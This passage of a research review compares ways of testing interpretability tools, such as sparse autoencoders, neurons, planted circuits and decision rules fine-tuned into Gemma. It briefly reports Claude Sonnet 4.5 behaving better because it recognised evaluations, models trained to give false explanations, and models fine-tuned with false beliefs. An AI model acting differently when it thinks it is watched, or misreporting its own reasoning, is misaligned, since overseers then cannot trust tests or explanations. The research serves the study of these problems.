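If the test's reliability is 0.9 for the game and 0.2 for language, a perfect true correlation would appear as only 0.42. A weak correlation could therefore mean that rankings from the game don't carry over to language, or that the language test is noisy.

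A strong correlation can also be luck when there are few designs. Five designs can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of these orderings either match a given ranking or differ from it by one swap of neighbours. Two unrelated tests would therefore agree that closely about 4% of the time. A convincing study would need many different SAEs and several training runs of each. The probing test with 113 datasets is the best candidate for the language side, since Chanin found it the most reliable.

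Better reconstruction does not replace such a test. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the study of 113 tasks, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about, although newer designs have improved that loss.

### Two kinds of neuron

Simon and Zou use the word "neuron" for something different from what researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic mean by it, so the contrast between their results may not mean that biology gives the wrong answer for language. In Simon and Zou's protein model, far fewer neurons than SAE features matched a database label. The Goodfire and Anthropic researchers concluded in late 2026 that the neurons of language models are largely interpretable.

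Simon and Zou's neurons are the dimensions of the activation that each layer passes to the next. The language studies examine units inside the MLP part of each layer. There is a mathematical reason to expect more from the second kind. A layer reads the activation $x$ by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. If we rotate the activation with a matrix $R$ and adjust $W$ to match, the result is the same:

$$(W R^{\top})(R x) = W x.$$

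If we make matching changes to the matrices that write to the activation, the model can behave exactly as before even though every raw dimension has changed its meaning. The model therefore doesn't need any single dimension to mean anything. MLP neurons are different because each one passes through a non-linear function $\sigma$ separately. In general, $\sigma(Rh)$ is not equal to $R\,\sigma(h)$, so replacing these neurons with mixtures of themselves would change the model.

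An MLP neuron also resembles an SAE feature. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by the neuron's current strength. The MLP's output is a sum of these vectors, like an SAE's reconstruction, except that the vectors are already part of the model.

The evidence that neurons in language models are interpretable is fairly strong. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word fragment to a few of its many "expert" MLPs. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.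 In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

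*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but single facts usually still depended on many neurons.

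The tests also differ in what counts as success. Simon and Zou required a match with a database label, while Tigges and colleagues accepted any short description that predicted the neuron's behaviour. A protein neuron could have one clear function and match no label. In the best comparison within biology, by Hinjos and Urcelay, MLP neurons did better than SAE features on one protein model and worse on another. The protein and language results therefore don't clearly contradict each other, but anyone who took Simon and Zou's result as a verdict on MLP neurons would have been misled by the word "neuron".

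Cammarata's argument also bears on how well small models can stand in for large ones. If superposition is the main reason neurons look confusing, neurons in a small network should mix more unrelated concepts than those in a large one. Cammarata instead reports that image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes stayed readable, and that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, small models are better substitutes than the superposition account implies.

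The sparsity evidence needs some correction, however. Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert out of their test. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

### Useful tasks and unknown concepts

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for testing methods directly on useful tasks in language models instead of arguing from results in other domains. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, and felt it learned little about whether SAEs were useful. The team learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, and then gave SAE research a lower priority.

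The team's favourite example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in one set of Anthropic's tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple method. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, from trying to decompose models fully towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

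Testing a method on a useful task is the most direct way to find out whether it is worth using, but it rarely shows why the method fails. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model lacks a single concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn it. In chess, researchers can distinguish between such explanations using probes, edits and exact labels. Known answers are therefore most valuable for finding out why a method fails.

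Both kinds of test can mislead people who optimise for them. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. Similarly, researchers could tune an SAE until it had one feature per chess square without making it any better at language. This is a good reason to doubt that any benchmark, even one with exact answers, could replace careful use of baselines and controls.

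Biology comes closest to being a realistic test with known answers. Large biological models learn from natural sequences much as language models learn from text, so they share more of the relevant properties with language models than a chess model does. Biologists can also run experiments to check features that no database explains. However, many biological labels are incomplete, so a low score in biology is weaker evidence against a method than a low score in a board game.

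Experiments matter because SAEs may be best at finding something new. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers name the concept in advance, such as detecting it or steering towards it, while the positive results come from tasks where the concept is what they are trying to find, such as what makes people click on a headline. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher couldn't have named the concept beforehand. Nanda makes the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the Google DeepMind team's work.

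If they are right, coverage measures the wrong ability. A dictionary that finds half of the chess variables, plus several that nobody had thought of, may be more useful for discovery than one that finds every square and nothing else. Tests with known answers still matter, because an SAE that misses most of the variables we can check probably misses many that we can't. A researcher looking for a hidden danger needs to know how often that happens.

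The claim about discovery also needs baselines. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to quickly find accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as whether the text ended in a bracket. They thought they could plausibly have found these differences without SAEs, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods did about as well at this kind of work.

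Researchers could use a known domain to test discovery directly by hiding the list of variables. Someone who had never heard of Othello could study only the features and the games, write down what the model seems to track, and then compare those notes with the rules. A second person could do the same with the model's neurons or with simple clusters of activations. Each person's score would be the number of real variables they found, including some that the usual list leaves out, such as recently flipped discs.

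## Planting known answers inside a language model

Researchers can also test an interpretability method on a language model, or at least on a model with the same architecture, by building or training a known rule or circuit into it. They then check whether the method finds this *planted answer*. Tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations also have a known answer, but they don't include a network that turns an input into an output. The table lists four ways to plant an answer, from least to most realistic.

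| Construction | What is realistic | Where the answer comes from | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program compiled into weights | The architecture | The program | Natural weights, superposition and language |
| A small network trained to follow a circuit | The architecture and the spread of the weights | The circuit imposed in training | Size, and all but one task per model |
| A well-studied task in an existing model | The model and how it learned the task | Earlier research on that model | Certainty about the answer |
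| A rule trained into an existing model | The model and everything else it knows | The training data | The natural way of learning the rule |

### A program turned into weights

Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate between attention and MLP layers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and the next attention layer averages the marks up to the current position. Of the 14 dimensions in the model's activations, 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer, so researchers know exactly what a method should find.

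Compiled models are much tidier than real networks. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own direction, so there is no superposition to undo. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the activations into fewer dimensions. The counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The compiled version uses a separate direction for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed version seems to store the place as a single number. Researchers who scored a method against the program would mark it wrong for correctly reporting the new coding. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar,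 and this example shows that training can change the known answer.

### A network trained to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary small transformers to compute their answers the way a given program does. A *circuit* is the set of components and connections that carries out a task. To impose a chosen circuit, the training procedure runs the model on one input while replacing a component's activation with its value from another input. For example, if the model runs on "aaaa" and the component that marks each "x" has its output replaced with its output on "xxxx", the last answer should change from 0 to 1, as it would if the same marks were replaced in the program.

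An earlier method trained only the components assigned to the circuit in this way, and the others could still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues added a term for them:

$$\ell\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; M_{C(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \;+\; \ell\big(P(b),\; M_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

Here $P$ is the program, $M$ is the transformer, and $\ell$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The model runs on input $b$, and the arrow means that a value from input $s$ replaces the usual one. $V$ is a variable in the program, $C(V)$ is the component assigned to it, and $U$ is a component outside the circuit. The added term is small only if replacing $U$ leaves the answer correct. Training also includes the ordinary task loss.

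The collection has 86 models, 85 of which follow compiled programs. Their weights look far more natural than those of the compiled models. On the counting task, the KL divergence from the weight distribution of a normally trained network was 0.16 for the collection's model and 6.87 for the compiled model.

The planted circuit is still not a complete description of the network. In the counting model, replacing any single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of the answers. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all of these components with their average activations at once, none of the answers was within 0.05 of the correct one. They attribute this to the size of the disturbance, which is plausible, but the result means that the planted circuit is a reliable answer key mainly for the kind of replacement used in training.

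### Scoring circuit-discovery methods

A circuit-discovery method gives every connection in the network a score. Because the true circuit is known, researchers can compute an AUROC, the probability that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 models. *ACDC* tests connections one at a time and drops those whose removal barely changes the model's output. *Edge attribution patching* is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once.

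ACDC clearly beat plain attribution patching: a randomly chosen AUROC for ACDC was higher than a randomly chosen one for attribution patching 91% of the time. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, did about as well as ACDC. ACDC also beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off, although earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no significant difference.

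Some of this ranking may come from how the models were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training continued until every replacement had the right effect. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have in a natural model.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit discovery on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit for completing sentences with the right name, and on existing language models doing the same task. In the existing models, they could only measure how far a circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

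| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (1 is best) | Distance, GPT-2 Small (0 is best) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

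Exact patching measures the effect of each connection directly, yet it did worst on the planted circuit and best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that testing connections separately can miss their joint effects. The result could also be noise, because the first column comes from a single small network and random scores should average 0.5. Information flow routes, which look for similar vectors without intervening, did well on the planted circuit but hardly beat random scores on Qwen. Only integrated gradients did well in all three columns. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in a later competition on this benchmark, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

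Gupta has since become pessimistic about the whole approach. In a personal account of *InterpBench*, Gupta calls the project elegant but useless, because it was slow to get working even on tiny programs and the number of replacements to check can grow exponentially with network size. The models are also unsuitable for testing SAEs, because each performs one task with too few variables to need superposition.

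### Completing a sentence with the right name

An existing language model has superposition and weights learned in ordinary training, but researchers who test a method on one have to find a task whose variables they already understand. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) chose sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on three variables: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

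From these variables, Makelov and colleagues built a *supervised dictionary*, with one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for "Mary is the name that appears once" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{once}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{once}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus one vector for each of the three variables. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, so the two are easy to compare. This reconstruction is a better standard for this comparison than a probe, because a probe only reads a variable and can't rebuild the activation.

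The comparison has three parts. To test reconstruction, the researchers replaced activations in the circuit with their reconstructions and measured how strongly GPT-2 still preferred the right name. Normally, the right name's log-probability is about 3.3 higher than the other name's, which makes it about 27 times as likely. They also removed the reconstruction from the activations and kept only what it had missed. If the reconstruction captured what the task needs, the model should then be unable to do the task.

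To test control, they changed one variable, for example by subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the vector for another name. The edit counts as correct if GPT-2 then predicts the same word as it does with an activation from a sentence that contains the new name. With an SAE, they made the edit by removing one feature and adding another. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, since an SAE with a feature for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing the whole activation.

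To measure interpretability, the researchers looked for the description, such as "the name that appears once is Mary", that matched each feature with the highest F1 score. Many features had an F1 above 0.8.

Standard SAEs trained on sentences of this kind reconstructed the activations well but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Gated SAEs, and especially TopK SAEs, edited almost as well as the supervised dictionary. They did best when Makelov and colleagues chose the features that brought the activation nearest to the target, and less well when the researchers chose features by their F1 scores for the names. SAEs with frozen random dictionary vectors edited much less accurately.

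The good results come from very favourable conditions. The training sentences differed in little besides the three variables, and the TopK SAEs were set to exactly three active features to match the known number of variables, which isn't known for ordinary text. Standard SAEs trained on general web text, which are closer to what researchers normally use, did worse at both reconstruction and editing.

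Mueller and colleagues found the same weakness in larger models, using published SAEs. In one test, they tried to change only which of four answers to a school science question the model had identified as correct. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, a method trained for this purpose succeeded 88% of the time. Changing selected raw dimensions of the activation worked 80% of the time, and changing selected SAE features only 70%.

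Their results for addition show the risk of relying on an assumed answer. They looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. If researchers set that variable to "no carry" while the model adds 17 and 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No method scored above 44% on Gemma. Gemma may not add the way people do on paper, in which case we can learn little about the methods from their low scores.

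Even for the name task, one of the most studied in the field, the right answer is uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues checked the accepted circuit in GPT-2, some components outside it had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the output of the first MLP, which the original study had not considered, changed the prediction 99.9% of the time. This is somewhat less of a problem for the supervised dictionary, because Makelov and colleagues also ran the reconstruction and editing tests on it, and it passed. But another set of variables might pass too.

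### Decision rules trained into Gemma

Training a rule into a language model removes most of this uncertainty. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to answer yes or no according to a randomly chosen decision tree. Each input has ten fields describing a car, a film or a request to an AI system, and the tree uses one to four of these fields. For example, a model might answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Every model had to match its tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

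A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third were not taught to explain their answers, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. Without this control, an interpretability method could seem to work even when asking the model would have revealed as much.

In each test, GPT-5.1 saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one method, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the answers for 90 other inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were right. The last column gives a score for whether the written rule named the right fields.

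| Information besides the ten answers | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations | F1 for fields, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
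| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

*Gradients* show how much a small change to the words of each field would shift the model between yes and no, and *relevance patching* is a refined version of the same idea. Only these two methods reliably helped, adding about 3 to 5 percentage points when there were no honest explanations to rely on. Relevance patching's lead grew to about 10 points when GPT-5.1 saw only three answers. SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activations into words, made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true and lowered accuracy when they were false.

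The gain from gradients looks smaller against a stronger baseline. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers, and takes a majority vote. Without using the model's internals, it was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, about as often as plain gradients. The program has an advantage because it considers only trees, and the true rule is a tree. Still, better use of the answers can provide some of what gradients seemed to add. The evidence for gradients is stronger on naming the right fields, where the program's F1 was 68.0%.

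An analysis of each method's field scores explains much of the difference. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance-patching scores and almost none of the variation in SAE scores. Logit-lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

The test suits gradients well because they measure almost exactly what it is meant to find, which is the parts of the input that change the decision. It is a poor test of SAEs, because Zhong and colleagues used published SAEs without retraining them on the fine-tuned models, so the dictionaries may contain nothing for the new rule. They also matched SAE features to fields through automatic descriptions, which could be wrong. The results are good evidence against using ready-made SAEs to find a newly learned rule, but weaker evidence against SAEs trained on the fine-tuned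 model itself.

Combining the existing methods in a better way might also help, but probably not by much. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants. On kinds of input it had not used for development, the best variant was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for relevance patching.

### Traces left by the training

The main objection to planted rules is that the training itself may make them easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models whose fine-tuning had a single narrow purpose. They trained 20 of these themselves to believe false facts, for example about baking, and took the other 13 from other researchers, including some that give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference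 in activations at each of the first five positions:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big].$$

This difference reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts are unrelated to that subject. The difference for the baking model translates to the word "culinary". Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes a joke about a barista and a physicist produces text about baking cakes.

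Minder and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained for. Given the differences and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general purpose in 91% of cases and gave a detailed, mostly correct account in 30%. Without the differences, the figures were 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

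The likely cause is that all the fine-tuning texts share a subject. A model can then lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, the three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text.

A method that finds a planted answer may therefore be detecting a constant shift that natural training would not have produced. It is less clear how far this applies to *Pando*. The subject of the decisions is already known there, and all ten fields appear in every input, so a shift towards cars wouldn't reveal which fields matter. A shift could reveal more in the models trained to explain themselves, because their training texts mention some fields more often than others. This is a guess, because Zhong and colleagues did not test activation differences.

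The most promising remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose of the fine-tuning. However, the models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well. Using fewer training texts had the same drawback, and blocking the concept during training helped only a little.

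In *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues tried mixing one general text into the training data for every four examples. Relevance patching still beat the baseline of the ten answers alone, by 3.3 points with instruction data and 8.6 with web text, compared with 7.3 without mixing. SAE features stayed within two points of the baseline in every case. These results don't suggest that the advantage of gradients depends on unmixed training, though they come from only 60 models per condition and nobody measured whether the traces had shrunk.

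If planting makes an answer easier to find, a method's failure to find it is stronger evidence than its success, provided the method had a fair chance. But planting can also put particular methods at a disadvantage, as the retraining problem with SAEs and the tiny gradients in *InterpBench* show. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how interpretable these specially trained models are depends strongly on the training method. Researchers could control for this by planting the same rule in several ways, retraining the SAEs each time, and reporting how much of the rule the simple activation difference already reveals.
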